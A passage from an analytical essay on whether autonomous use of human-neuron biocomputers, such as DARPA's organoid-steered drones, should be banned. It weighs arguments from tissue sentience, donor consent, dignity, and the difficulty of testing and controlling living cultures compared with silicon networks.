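A UNU-CRIS white paper comes closer to the question of human control, though in healthcare rather than warfare. It treats neural organoids as one possible route to sentient AI and raises the prospect that such systems will make life-and-death decisions about patients. It proposes "adaptive governance", meaning rules that change with the technology. Patients could revise their consent over time, the public would take part in policy, and specialists from several fields would work on the rules together.

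In the white paper, UNU-CRIS also calls it simplistic to settle accountability by putting a person in the loop, because people would be reluctant to go against a machine's diagnosis. That is a serious objection to relying on a person's signature. But UNU-CRIS doesn't conclude from this that hospitals should keep such systems away from critical decisions, and it offers no test for when a supervisor is really in control.

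The organoid researchers' own commitments mainly concern the tissue and its donors. Hartung and colleagues favour "embedded ethics", in which an ethicist works within the research team, as one does at Hartung's laboratory. They also summarise the Baltimore Declaration, an early call for scientists to develop organoid intelligence while guarding against emergent consciousness and protecting donors through continuing ethical discussion.

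In January 2024, Hartung and colleagues called for international agreement, perhaps led by the World Health Organization or a UN bioethics committee. It would first cover consent, the review of research on embryos and human-animal mixtures, data sharing, and restrictions on "complex cognitive organoids". Rules on commercial use and advanced neural interfaces could follow within five to ten years. Cortical Labs had not yet sold a CL1 when they wrote this, and DARPA had not yet asked for a drone.

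No item on this agenda concerns weapons or unsupervised action, although the same article lists robotics as a goal. Hartung and colleagues expect organoid controllers to let machines learn and make decisions more flexibly in the real world. They also describe work in Alysson Muotri's laboratory, where an organoid's electrical activity moved a spider-shaped robot, and the robot's sensors sent signals back to the tissue when the robot neared a wall.

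They do ask whether anyone can make such systems reliable, and they call for strict quality control. That is a kind of safety commitment, but they have a stake in the technology and don't say which uses they would refuse.

### Monitoring and guidance instead of a ban

Experts writing in *Science* want an international body to follow organoid research and offer ethical and policy guidance. The Lifeboat Foundation's news account mentions no prohibition. It notes that US agencies were putting new money into organoids at the time, including $87 million in initial contracts from the National Institutes of Health.

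Participants at the Asilomar Conference agreed that the field urgently needs permanent monitoring, better communication with the public, and guidance broad enough to anticipate ethical problems. Most working groups preferred guidance to binding regulation. Some participants thought an oversight body should be ready to recommend regulation if guidance failed, but should not become a regulator itself. Patient advocates said they did not want research to slow down.

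The conference report warns against "premature prohibition". It argues that a ban on research would rest on speculation, because nobody knows what capacities organoids might develop. It also calls for a continued willingness to impose restrictions if monitoring shows they are needed.

This is a good argument for letting laboratories grow and study organoids. It is a much weaker argument against banning their use to control dangerous machines, where the same ignorance is a reason for caution. A designer who can't predict what the tissue will do has reason to deny it control, whether or not the tissue could ever feel anything.

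Participants discussing biocomputing at Asilomar asked whether donors should give separate consent for it, what moral status a hybrid of organoid and machine might have, and how to think about creating and destroying tissue solely for computing. Sceptics questioned whether the technology meets any real need. The military discussion was about the use of organoids to develop bioweapons that attack the nervous system. The report has no clause on tissue that controls a weapon or any other autonomous machine.

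Next, scientists, patients, funders and others would spend two to three years producing a first working draft of guidelines. The guidelines would cover animal welfare, donor consent for new uses, dual-use research, communication and the move to clinical treatment. If this process had begun when the report appeared, it would end between autumn 2028 and autumn 2029. A contractor could fly its drone in O-Circuit's first official test in early 2028, before the draft guidelines are complete.

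A working group at Asilomar pointed out that nobody knows how much neural organoid research is under way, because no central record exists. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants British universities and companies to log every project with their research governance teams, and funders, regulators and tissue banks to work out how to collect the details centrally. If companies complied and the records included each project's intended use, regulators could see when a project moved from studying disease to controlling equipment.

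The Council also wants the government to examine options for future statutory regulation of emerging biotechnologies. It asks research funders to pay for public engagement, partly to learn whether people see "red lines" that organoid research should not cross, but it draws none itself. A public consultation could use autonomous weapons or detention as examples, but none of the nine recommendations mentions computing, military use or autonomous machines.

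One recommendation would prohibit UK tissue banks from supplying tissue to projects abroad whose intended use would break UK law or accepted UK ethical standards. If Parliament later banned a particular use of neural tissue, this rule would stop UK tissue banks from supplying tissue for that use to a laboratory in a country that still allowed it, but it would not affect cells obtained elsewhere.

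### Governments and treaty bodies

The nearest United Nations text is *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (2025), a primer from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. It discusses what neurotechnology could mean for export controls and for talks on autonomous weapons. But it covers technology that monitors, interacts with or alters the nervous system, and its examples are implants, brain-computer interfaces and neuromodulation devices. That description does not easily cover neurons on a chip that steer a drone.

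Proposed general bans on autonomous weapons would reach further. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) outlines a treaty that would ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control, whatever their computers are made of. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human oversight, as TechRadar reports in *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*. Either ban would apply to a weapon run by neurons, but not to a biocomputer that kept someone in a cell or set the dose of an implanted pump.

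## Do the origin and possible sentience of the cells justify a ban?

Many people's first objections to a drone steered by human neurons are about the neurons themselves. The cells might come to feel something, the donor may never have agreed to this use, or human cells may not belong in a weapon. The evidence for the consent objection is already strong enough to justify new rules. But a ban on autonomous use would still allow the same tissue to do the same work if a person approved each output, and that approval does little to address any of these objections.

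### Could the tissue suffer?

The argument from moral risk runs as follows:

1. Human neurons can support experience, since they do so in every conscious person.
2. Nobody knows which arrangements of neurons are enough for experience, so tissue in a computer might come to feel, and perhaps to suffer.
3. It is wrong to impose a real risk of suffering for the sake of a task that an unfeeling machine could do.
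4. So nobody should put living human neurons to such work.

The second premise is weak because few researchers think existing cultures are conscious. *Ethical Challenges and Governance Strategies for Microphysiological Systems Technology*, a review, calls this the prevailing international consensus. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor quoted in Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026), says that organoids lack a brain's architecture and compares them to a stairwell, which is only one part of a skyscraper.

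The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) points out in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* that a brain-dead human, who has no functioning brainstem, is not sentient, and that current organoids have no functioning brainstem either. But he sees early warning signs that research may create some form of sentience in the near future.

Even tissue built to model pain probably doesn't feel it. Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford linked four organoids to reproduce the pathway that carries pain signals to the brain. The bioethicist Alta Charo says in KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026) that this network lacks the circuitry to feel pain. She adds that such linked organoids, called assembloids, make worrying capacities seem closer.

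Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, report that neuroscientists commonly consider consciousness in today's organoids "highly improbable". Harris and colleagues find the usual arguments for this view, such as the lack of a body and senses, too simplistic, but they also think concern about current organoids is premature at best. They compare organoids with brain tissue that surgeons and researchers have removed from people and animals. Such tissue can be much larger than an organoid, has a mature structure and may have formed memories, yet people generally treat it as unconscious. This comparison is a good reply to anyone alarmed by a culture that sorts digits, but it isn't decisive, because people treat removed tissue as unconscious by convention, without measuring whether it is.

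The main dissent comes from Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*. They note that the most advanced organoids have more neurons than a cockroach and produce rhythms similar to those in the brains of premature infants. Scientists once doubted that a human brain could begin to develop outside an embryo, but organoids have shown that it can. Wood and colleagues therefore want sceptics to explain why consciousness, of all the brain's functions, would not appear as organoids mature.

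That is a fair question about the future, but a sceptic's failure to answer it wouldn't show that consciousness is likely. Wood and colleagues also limit their argument to assembloids and to organoids with several brain regions. The CL1 and DishBrain, the system that played *Pong*, use flat cultures, so the best recent case for taking organoid consciousness seriously doesn't cover them.

### What theories of consciousness imply

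The size of the risk depends heavily on which theory of consciousness is right. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how much information a system generates as a unified whole. According to Wood and colleagues, some of its supporters set the threshold so low that a system could meet it with few neurons and no contact with the outside world. If these supporters are right, even a simple cell culture might have a trace of experience. But Patel and colleagues note that the theory is far from universally accepted.

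Global workspace theory is stricter, as it holds that information becomes conscious only when the brain broadcasts it across widely distributed networks. An organoid with several connected regions might one day meet that condition, but a single layer of similar cells has few distinct regions to broadcast between. The temporal theory, which concerns how a brain tracks its environment, requires input from both the body and its surroundings, so it excludes most organoids, which receive neither.

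Exclusion on these grounds is less secure for a computer. In *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, Croxford and Bayne (2024) argue partly that consciousness depends on embodiment, and they describe most organoids as completely cut off from sensory input and motor output. The kind of machine DARPA wants, in which tissue follows a smell and steers a drone, would have both. This common argument is therefore weakest for such a machine, although the connection may be very thin (the food-finding culture received one of three possible values).

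Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, assess DishBrain by the free energy principle, the theory its makers use. They think DishBrain may not be conscious but that refined successors very possibly could be, and that its design risks creating artificial suffering. If feeling bad has something to do with input that a system can't predict, DishBrain's training, which punishes mistakes with random pulses, may cause such suffering.

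Milford and colleagues also consider whether anyone could measure consciousness in such a system. One existing index measures how complex the response of a person's cortex is to a magnetic pulse, and it can distinguish waking patients from sleeping or anaesthetised ones. DishBrain probably has too few neurons to score highly. Infants score differently from adults on such tests, so even if a culture produced a score, nobody would know how to interpret it.

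### The dispute over "sentient"

In their 2022 paper on DishBrain, Kagan and colleagues concluded that a layer of neurons in a dish had shown "intelligent and sentient behavior". They defined sentience as responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. A system was sentient in this sense if it learned how the outside world affected it and how its actions affected the world, and could infer when to act. In ethics, however, "sentient" usually means able to feel pleasure or pain.

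Thirty researchers objected in the same journal in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). Two neuroscientists wrote the text, and the others commented on it and signed. They challenged the original paper's key claim and defended the negative reaction among scientists as legitimate. When the original paper appeared, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre described its results as simple circuit responses, though scientifically important ones.

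In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) of the DishBrain team defended their use of "sentience", saying they had meant it to be "deflationary". Their branch of theory gives several everyday words technical meanings. "Surprise", for instance, is a mathematical measure of information. They also reported that less than 9% of the response to their work was negative, though this is little evidence that they chose the right word. They did agree that the field needs shared definitions, and proposed that papers include glossaries.

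Harris and colleagues write that public claims of sentience in a dish have been "criticized and walked back". "Walked back" is too strong for DishBrain, since the 2023 letter stands by the term "sentience".

The dispute is partly about what "sentient" means, but a legislator would have to resolve it. A reinforcement learning program trained to play *Pong* also adapts to its input and learns when to act, so it arguably meets the DishBrain definition. A ban on "sentient" biocomputers could therefore cover ordinary software if the law used the technical definition, and no existing machine if it used the ethical one.

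Some of DishBrain's makers later wrote a paper with ethicists on moral status. In Science in Public's *Does a brain in a dish have moral rights?*, which announced the paper, the bioethicist Tamra Lysaght says that human-like intelligence doesn't by itself confer moral status. The announcement refers to Jeremy Bentham's test for animals, which was whether they can suffer. By that test, playing *Ms. Pac-Man* as well as a person would not be enough to entitle a culture to protection.

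### What a supervisor would change for the tissue

If the tissue could suffer, human oversight of its decisions would not protect it. In the custody example, an officer who signs or rejects each hold protects the arrested person, but the neurons receive the same pulses either way. Much of the harm might occur in training, before anyone deploys the machine. A culture that played *Pong* under close supervision would run the same risk of suffering as one that steered a weapon without supervision.

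The cells' human origin doesn't add much to the argument either. Mice can suffer, so anyone who worries that cultured human neurons might feel something has reason to worry about cultured mouse neurons too.

High stakes may count in favour of a use. If engineers could make a life-saving implanted pump only with living neurons, the benefit might justify a small risk to the tissue. The same risk would be much harder to justify for a game of *Doom*. The moral-risk argument would therefore support limits on the kind of tissue people may use, perhaps starting with organoids that combine several brain regions. Those limits would have to apply to laboratories and games as well as weapons.

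Harris and colleagues oppose even that for now. They fear that laws written for hypothetical consciousness would lead to unjustified moratoriums and distract from animals that clearly can suffer. Wood and colleagues ask for continuing assessment, which would be compatible with waiting for better evidence before setting legal limits.

### What did the donors agree to?

The argument from consent doesn't depend on what the tissue feels:

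1. People who donate cells are entitled to decide what kinds of purpose the cells serve.
2. Many donors agreed only to medical or biological research.
3. Running a computer, and above all a weapon, is a different kind of purpose.
4. So nobody should use those donors' cells for it without asking them.

A group of researchers made a version of this argument in *Nature* in July 2026. They consider consent a more immediate problem than consciousness, according to Exame's *Células cerebrais humanas podem virar computadores — e isso preocupa cientistas* (2026). Someone who donates tissue for cancer research may not imagine it could end up in a biocomputer, and consent forms rarely mention computing or engineering.

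They cite the Havasupai, a Native American people, as a cautionary example. In the 1990s members of the tribe gave blood for diabetes research. Years later they learned that researchers had also used it to study ancestry and mental illness, and the discovery led to a court case.

Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate* reports the order of preference that the researchers propose:

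1. Scientists establish new stem cell lines from donors who explicitly agree to biocomputing.
2. If that isn't possible, they go back to earlier donors and ask for renewed consent.
3. If neither is feasible, an independent ethics committee decides whether they may use existing samples.

The researchers admit that it will be hard to renew consent for old samples whose donors nobody can trace. The principle is not very controversial, even in the industry. Patel and colleagues, two of whom work for Cortical Labs, also think donors should know that their cells may go into systems that process information or learn.

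Many donors gave "broad consent", which allows future research that nobody had planned when they signed. However, *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, a legal analysis, finds broad consent generally inappropriate for "controversial uses" to which some donors would probably object. Whether biocomputing is such a use depends on what people think of it.

### What donors and the public object to

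The most useful figures come from *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research* (Kataoka, Koike and Sawai, 2025), which surveyed 326 people in Japan through a crowdsourcing site in December 2022. Nine in ten had never heard of brain organoids, so the survey explained them first.

| Would you donate cells? | Yes | It depends | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For organoid research explained in advance | 12% | 64% | 24% | not offered |
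| To an institution that might make organoids without asking again | 15% | 37% | 36% | 13% |

Purpose made a large difference. Between 61% and 70% would donate for each medical purpose listed, but only 42% would for basic research on the brain. Of the 78 people who had at first refused to donate at all, at least 44 then accepted some purpose on the list. Some people who had agreed to donate might well change their minds likewise if the purpose were military, though nobody tested this.

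Of the 74 people who explained why they would not give broad consent, 34 wanted to know more about the research and 14 feared unethical use. (The paper gives higher percentages for these reasons than the counts support, apparently because it divides by 64.)

Kataoka and colleagues report mixed findings from other studies on broad consent. All 67 Americans interviewed in one study accepted it for organoid research with a medical purpose, but they wanted to be told or asked again about any use beyond the original scope. In workshops in Italy, Greece and Denmark, only 7 of 51 participants accepted broad consent without restrictions.

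In the same Japanese survey, more than 90% of respondents supported organoid research for each of four scientific or medical purposes (Sawai, Koike and Kataoka, 2026, *Japanese attitudes toward human brain organoid research*). Yet 95% worried about unanticipated risks, 84% about commercialisation, 75% about consciousness and 48% about human dignity.

Some of this concern rests on misunderstanding, since 84% also feared that someone could clone the donor, which growing an organoid does not do. The worry about consciousness is harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding, because it was slightly stronger among people who scored better on a test of the facts.

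The participants were paid volunteers from one website, with more men than women and nobody aged 70 or over. Neither Japanese paper included questions about computing or weapons. The surveys therefore support the claim that donors care what their cells are used for and want to be asked, but they don't show how many would refuse to let their cells be used in a biocomputer, or whether having a human supervisor would change anyone's mind.

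### Consent can be obtained

The best reply to the consent argument is that researchers can ask donors for consent. The *Nature* proposal itself assumes that explicit consent would make biocomputing acceptable. As with the veto in Elrakhawi's model law, a single willing donor could be enough to supply an army, and the consent argument would then no longer count against the army's drone.

Informed consent may become harder to obtain if organoids grow more complex. *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research* explains that uncertainty about consciousness is a problem for both broad consent and consent to a specific project. Donors can't weigh a possibility that researchers can't describe. But this problem would apply equally to a system under human supervision.

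The third step in the *Nature* proposal would need to change to cover weapons. A committee might reasonably guess that a person who gave cells for cancer research would accept their use in epilepsy research, but it would have much less reason to assume that the same person would accept their use in a weapon, given how strongly the purpose affected Japanese respondents' answers. Legislators could allow committee approval only for uses close to the original purpose and require explicit consent for all others, and cell banks could write the same condition into their licences.

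That would be a real restriction, and it could take effect now. It would also apply to a weapon with an officer approving every shot, because a donor who agreed only to cancer research didn't agree to that use either.

### Human cells in an instrument of killing

The dignity argument is meant to hold even for tissue that feels nothing and comes from a willing donor:

1. Human tissue deserves a special respect because it comes from a human being.
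2. Building it into an instrument of killing violates that respect.
3. So nobody should build such an instrument.

Based on a limited search, no author appears to have developed this argument for weapons. *Ethical review key considerations for organoid applications in biomedical research* comes fairly close, warning that connecting brain organoids to AI or robots may endanger human dignity. But the concern is that the hybrid may develop human-like attributes, so the objection depends on what the tissue can do. *Knowledge graphs of ethical concerns of cerebral organoids* lists dignity and the "instrumentalization of humans" among the concerns it surveys, but does not develop an argument from them.

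The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Neuromodulating mammals for military operations* discusses a related case in military ethics, in which armed forces use technology to manipulate animals' brains. It accepts that there is precedent for using animals in war and objects mainly to overriding the animal's neural integrity and agency. This objection is hard to apply to a culture grown on a chip, because the culture has never had an independent life to override.

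One reason to reject the dignity argument is that dignity may belong to individual human beings and not to tissue detached from them. Lavazza and Pizzetti hold this view, as *The legal personhood of human brain organoids* recounts, and conclude that the law should not treat organoids as persons. If they are right, neurons on a chip have no dignity to violate.

*The legal personhood of human brain organoids* rejects their conclusion because, by the same reasoning, giving legal personhood to companies, which aren't human at all, would reduce human dignity even more. That is a good answer about personhood, but it doesn't show that detached tissue has dignity.

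A defender could say that the act is wrong because of what it expresses. Most people think it is wrong to desecrate a corpse, although a corpse feels nothing and is no longer a person. This is probably the most persuasive form of the argument. But laboratories routinely grow human cells and expose them to poisons to test drugs, and few people call that desecration, so the objection must be to killing in particular.

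But armies already use whole human beings to kill, sometimes by conscription. If a soldier may aim a gun, it isn't obvious why a willing donor's neurons shouldn't be allowed to help aim one. A defender of the ban can answer that a soldier can judge and refuse, while neurons in a dish can't. That answer has some force, but a silicon chip can't refuse either, so the objection is now to the absence of a person who decides rather than to the origin of the cells.

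As it stands, the dignity argument is a poor fit for a ban on autonomous use. It would rule out a weapon containing human neurons even if an officer approved every shot, but allow a fully autonomous weapon run by mouse neurons. It also barely applies to a human-tissue computer that keeps someone in prison, because nobody dies.

### Versions that do depend on autonomy

Opponents of autonomous weapons often make a different dignity argument, about the person who is killed. They consider it an affront for a machine that can't understand what a life is to take one without a human decision. Nothing suggests that cultured neurons understand death any better or worse than a chip does, so the argument applies to all autonomous weapons and gives no reason for a special rule on tissue.

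A consent form could also let donors rule out autonomous uses by permitting computing only where a person decides on each serious act. The condition would bind anyone who used those donors' cells, but it would not apply to cells from donors who didn't choose it.

The moral-risk argument is indirectly connected to autonomy. A machine that acts alone for long periods may need tissue that remembers what it learns and responds to rich sensory input, and researchers worry more about tissue of that kind. A ban on autonomous use might therefore reduce demand for such tissue. However, supervised machines would benefit from the same abilities, so limiting the tissue directly would address the risk more reliably.

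One version of the argument does depend on both the cells' human origin and the lack of human supervision. The same review of organoid ethics that raises dignity also mentions the tendency to attribute human moral qualities to machines. People who hear that human brain cells steer a drone may think it has something like human judgement, and may then be more willing to let it act alone or to blame it when it kills the wrong person. If that happened, the cells' human origin would add a danger to autonomous use that it doesn't add to supervised use.

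This is still speculation, and a rule against advertising such machines as having human judgement might be enough to deal with the problem. Researchers could test the idea cheaply by showing two groups the same drone with the same record of errors, telling only one group that its processor contains human neurons, and asking both how much they would let it do unsupervised.

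## Is living tissue harder to control than silicon?

A person who has to approve every output can reject a bad one, whatever caused it. When nobody checks, safety depends on the machine's reliability. So if a neural culture is harder to predict, test and correct than a chip, that is a stronger reason to stop it from acting alone than to object to its use under supervision. The same worry motivates calls to prohibit unpredictable weapons of any kind.

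The fair comparison for a culture of living cells is a trained artificial neural network on ordinary digital hardware. A computer stores what the network has learned in a file, as a list of numbers called weights, while a culture holds what it has learned in the connections between its cells. Most of the practical differences follow from this.

### Reading, copying and restoring

An engineer can read every weight and intermediate value in an artificial network, but electrodes in a culture sample only part of the firing. Zhou and colleagues put up to 200,000 neurons on chips with 60 electrodes, or roughly one for every 3,300 neurons. The electrodes don't record the strength of the connections, so researchers have to infer it from the spikes. Denser arrays would capture more of the firing, but researchers would still have to infer connection strength.

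The difference between tissue and silicon is wider for copying. A developer can copy a weight file a thousand times, and a test of one copy is good evidence about the others. There appears to be no comparable way to copy a culture. Zhou and colleagues store their cells in liquid nitrogen, but they freeze them 30 or 40 days into their growth, before putting them on the chip, where the cells mature for another 60 days. Freezing therefore preserves cells that can form a network, but nothing that a network has learned.

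Nobody can restore an earlier version of a culture after a feedback session makes it worse, because the earlier network no longer exists. Feedback can change a culture's connections permanently, according to the survey by Schottlender and colleagues. With an artificial network, the developer can undo a bad update by reloading the old file.

In Zhou and colleagues' comparison with software, the best cultures outscored standard learning algorithms over five short episodes, and the algorithms needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up. With up to 1,000 episodes, the algorithms levelled off at about 75% of the maximum score. An engineer could save the software at that point and use it indefinitely, but a culture that reached the same score would keep changing.

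### Drift

When a developer stops training an artificial network, its weights stay the same, but there is no equivalent way to stop a living culture from learning. The network may still do worse over time because its inputs no longer resemble its training data, a problem that Harris and colleagues list among the observed risks of AI.

*Dynamic sampling of non-stationary spontaneous activity in dissociated neuronal networks* (*Dynamic sampling*, 2026) measures how quickly the most active sites in a culture change. The researchers identified the 100 most active electrodes in the first half hour of each recording and checked how many remained in the top 100 later. After 34 hours, an average of 47.8% had dropped out across nine recordings (95% confidence interval 34.4% to 61.2%). A decoder still reading only the original 100 would then have missed almost half of the 100 most active electrodes.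 The study measured firing without a task, so it doesn't show how much a machine's commands would have changed.

Engineers can adjust the software to follow the drift. Several standard spike-sorting methods in Schottlender and colleagues' survey need periodic retraining for this reason. But each retraining changes the machine, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

Feedback can also make a culture perform worse. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the match between odour and move rose from 39% to 53% over five episodes with the best 1% of settings, but fell from 21% to 16% with the worst 1%. Chance would give 33%. In the digit experiment, Schottlender and colleagues found that most settings gave much lower accuracy with live feedback than in passive tests. A good score on recorded responses is therefore poor evidence of how a culture will perform in use.

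*Information encoding and decoding in in-vitro neural networks on micro electrode arrays* (2024) illustrates the danger of shifting responses with the example of a self-driving car that recognises buildings one day and mistakes them for highways the next. It gives two reasons why a living network's responses may shift. Cultures develop from near silence to synchronised bursts and then often to more complex activity, and their chemical environment varies because technicians feed them only every few days.

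Some of this variability may be hard to separate from the adaptability that makes tissue attractive. Several studies in Schottlender and colleagues' survey suggest that cultures operate near a critical state, where they are most sensitive to stimulation and their responses vary most. Operating there may help them adapt. If so, making a culture steadier might also make it learn more slowly.

### Variation and death

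Harris and colleagues classify high variability between batches of organoids as an observed risk. Talavera and Ulmann explain that even under controlled conditions, stem cells in an organoid differentiate spontaneously, so its structure and mix of cells vary. Zhou and colleagues dealt with variation between flat cultures by running each setting on several cultures at once and combining the scores. They found 12 settings out of 1,296 that gave consistent improvement.

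Those settings also worked on different cultures in later sessions, so a training method can carry over from one culture to another, at least on a simple task. A safety tester would also need to know whether two cultures trained the same way make the same mistakes, and this result doesn't show that they do.

Artificial networks also vary, since training from different random starting points produces different networks. But the developer can test several, choose the best and copy it.

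Published results probably make cultures look steadier than they are. Schottlender and colleagues warn in their survey that researchers rarely report negative or unstable results, which hides the ways such systems fail.

Talavera and Ulmann report that organoids last from about 100 days to 15 months or more, depending on upkeep and use. Tanveer, Patel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Starting a Synthetic Biological Intelligence Lab from Scratch* that cultured neurons need a sterile environment, a steady temperature and regular changes of medium to bring nutrients and remove waste. Nutrients penetrate only about 0.3 millimetres into tissue without blood vessels, so the core of a thicker organoid dies. When a chip fails, its program can be restored from a backup, but a replacement culture has to be retrained and retested.

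A dying culture may not fail in an obvious way, because the machine can keep issuing commands after the neurons stop working. Zhou and colleagues' decoder picks whichever region shows the highest relative activity, even if that activity is meaningless. In their test without cells, the output still matched the odour in roughly one step in ten. A machine of this kind would need a separate check on the health of its tissue.

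### Which part produced the command?

The encoder and decoder can also learn, so it may be unclear which part of the machine has acquired a skill. The best-known example is the *Doom* demonstration. Buntz reports that Sean Cole warned his decoder might learn to play without the neurons.

Cole, in *doom-neuron*, the page that hosts his code, replies that the decoder in the video was too simple to do this. It computed a score for each possible action $a$ as a weighted sum of the spikes on each channel:

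$$s_a = \sum_i w_{a,i}\, n_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of spikes on channel $i$, and $w_{a,i}$ is the weight the decoder gives that channel for action $a$. There is no constant term, so without spikes every action ties at zero. Cole adds that the system learned nothing when he replaced the neurons' spikes with random ones or with none.

That is good evidence that the decoder needs a signal, but weaker evidence that the cells do the learning, because the encoder learns too. According to the documentation for the *doom neuron* code, a reinforcement learning program trains the encoder to choose which channels to stimulate and how. Suppose the encoder learns to stimulate channel 12 when the best move is a left turn, because the neurons near that channel then fire and the decoder reads their firing as "left". The neurons would then be passing on a decision that software had already made. Random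 spikes would disrupt this relay just as they would disrupt learning in the tissue, so Cole's test can't distinguish between them.

According to the documentation, reward still improved after the developers froze the encoder. This rules out the encoder as the source of those gains, but they could have come from a decoder that was still learning, so a convincing test would freeze both.

*We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (Buntz, 2026) describes a test of the same code without living cells. On the main computer, the player passed a set score in 27% of episodes when the software's stand-in for the neural signal was intact, 7% when it was replaced with noise, and 8% when it was replaced with silence. Buntz concludes that the decoder doesn't play the game on its own, and that a software-only test can't show that living neurons do the learning. Since the player reached the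 27% rate without neurons, a signal with the right structure may be enough, whatever produces it. The results also depended heavily on the random starting point of each run.

Zhou and colleagues handled the problem much better. They kept the encoder and decoder fixed, and they stimulated one central region equally distant from the three regions that the decoder read. All the central electrodes received the same pulses, so the input carried a pulse rate but no direction, and only the tissue could turn that rate into activity in a particular place.

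Even so, one of their controls shows that a machine with its left and right commands crossed could appear, from its score, to be learning. Shuffling the decoder's regions removed the improvement on average. But when they swapped only left and right, the match still rose from 33% to 41%, because the cultures had mostly learned when to move forward.

O-Circuit faces the same problem. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) leaves each team and the government's testers to agree on which data will show that the tissue generates the outputs. One questioner asked about a test using lifeless material and a fixed decoder, arguing that without it, a rising score might reflect a better decoder and be weak evidence about the tissue. DARPA answered only that it would provide its evaluation framework when the programme began.

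After an accident, investigators who have a digital network's weights and a log of its inputs can usually rerun the event and change one part at a time. They can replay the same pulses into a tissue culture, but the culture has changed since the accident and may respond differently. If they can't tell whether the tissue or the software caused the error, they don't know which to repair.

### How many tests would be enough?

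Suppose a drone completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the drone fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700.

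O-Circuit's second phase allows five minutes for finding the source of a smell. At five minutes a trial, 3,000 trials take 250 hours, or more than ten days without a break. O-Circuit aims for tissue that keeps a skill for 72 hours without training. The table shows how much a tester could establish in 72 hours and in other periods if nothing went wrong.

| Continuous testing | Trials | Failure rate the tester can rule out |
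|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (phase 1 memory target) | 288 | above about 1 in 96 |
| 72 hours (phase 2 memory target) | 864 | above about 1 in 288 |
| 5 days (longest demonstration visit DARPA expects) | 1,440 | above about 1 in 480 |
| 250 hours | 3,000 | above about 1 in 1,000 |

A culture that only just met the memory target could lose its skill before the tester had finished. Retraining it halfway through would change it, so the culture that finished the test would not be the one that had passed the earlier trials. The target is a minimum, so a good culture might remember for longer, but the tester would have to show that too. Present performance is far from this standard. In the digit experiment, the best session on an easier task had an error rate of 4.4%, or 44 in 1,000.

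The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The trials are independent, so one doesn't affect the next. In a culture each stimulus may change the network, so testing changes the thing under test.
- The failure rate stays constant during testing and afterwards. Drift makes this doubtful.
- The trials resemble real use. A drone that finds its target indoors may fail in wind.
- Someone can recognise a failure when it happens.
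- Results from one culture don't carry over to another, so each new culture needs its own 3,000 trials.

The last assumption makes the most difference to how long testing takes. A developer can test an artificial network by running 100 identical copies at once, with 30 trials each, and finish in two and a half hours. The result holds for every later copy under the same conditions.

A tester could also run 100 cultures at once, but this would only put an upper bound on the average failure rate of cultures made that way, not show that any particular one was safe. By the same formula, if none of the 100 cultures turns out to be defective, up to 3% of all such cultures might still be. That rate might be acceptable for a gas detector, but it would be hard to defend for a weapon, because a defective unit could make the same fatal error repeatedly.

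If manufacturers learned to grow very similar cultures, they could test samples from each batch, as makers of medicines do. O-Circuit doesn't make this a priority. When a contractor asked about scaling and manufacturability, including reproducibility between batches, DARPA answered that scaling and manufacturability are not evaluation criteria. DARPA also sets no common statistical standard. Each team defines its own measurements and assesses how repeatable its score is, then works with the testers to validate them. If a culture deteriorates during a demonstration, DARPA will decide case by case whether the team may substitute a backup prepared in the same way. That is reasonable for research, but a safety certificate would need evidence that the backup behaves like the original.

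Ten days is not prohibitively long, since it is about 6% of the six months for which Cortical Labs says its machine keeps neurons alive. The harder problem is knowing whether a result from the first day still holds on the tenth, or in the second month.

### Opaque chips, off switches and hard limits

Defenders of tissue can reply that large silicon models are opaque too, which is a strong objection to banning tissue merely because nobody fully understands it. Harris and colleagues list "black-box opacity" as an observed risk of AI, and an engineer who can read billions of weights still can't predict everything the model will do. But opacity matters less when engineers can repeat an experiment. They can give a fixed model the same input, alter one internal value, see what changes, and then restore the original. The first test on a tissue culture may change the tissue, so a second test may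 start from a different state.

Another reply is that tissue is easy to switch off. Neurons on a chip can act only through the decoder, so cutting that connection stops them at once, even if life support keeps running. A culture also can't copy itself to another computer. These are advantages over software that can spread through a network, and there is little basis for fears that a biocomputer will escape control that way. But a silicon chip that runs a drone can be switched off too. With either, a person or another device has to notice the error in time, and switching off is not always safe. A drone may fall on someone, and a patient may need the next dose from an implanted pump.

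The most useful reply is that conventional electronics can set limits the tissue can't override. In their survey, Schottlender and colleagues describe tissue as a possible co-processor in a larger digital system whose digital parts keep deterministic control. O-Circuit's drones can work this way, because the tissue supplies directions and an existing system flies the drone. An engineer could add a boundary the drone can't cross, or a maximum dose for the pump. Manufacturers could test such a limiter once and copy it, so they would have to prove much less about the neurons.

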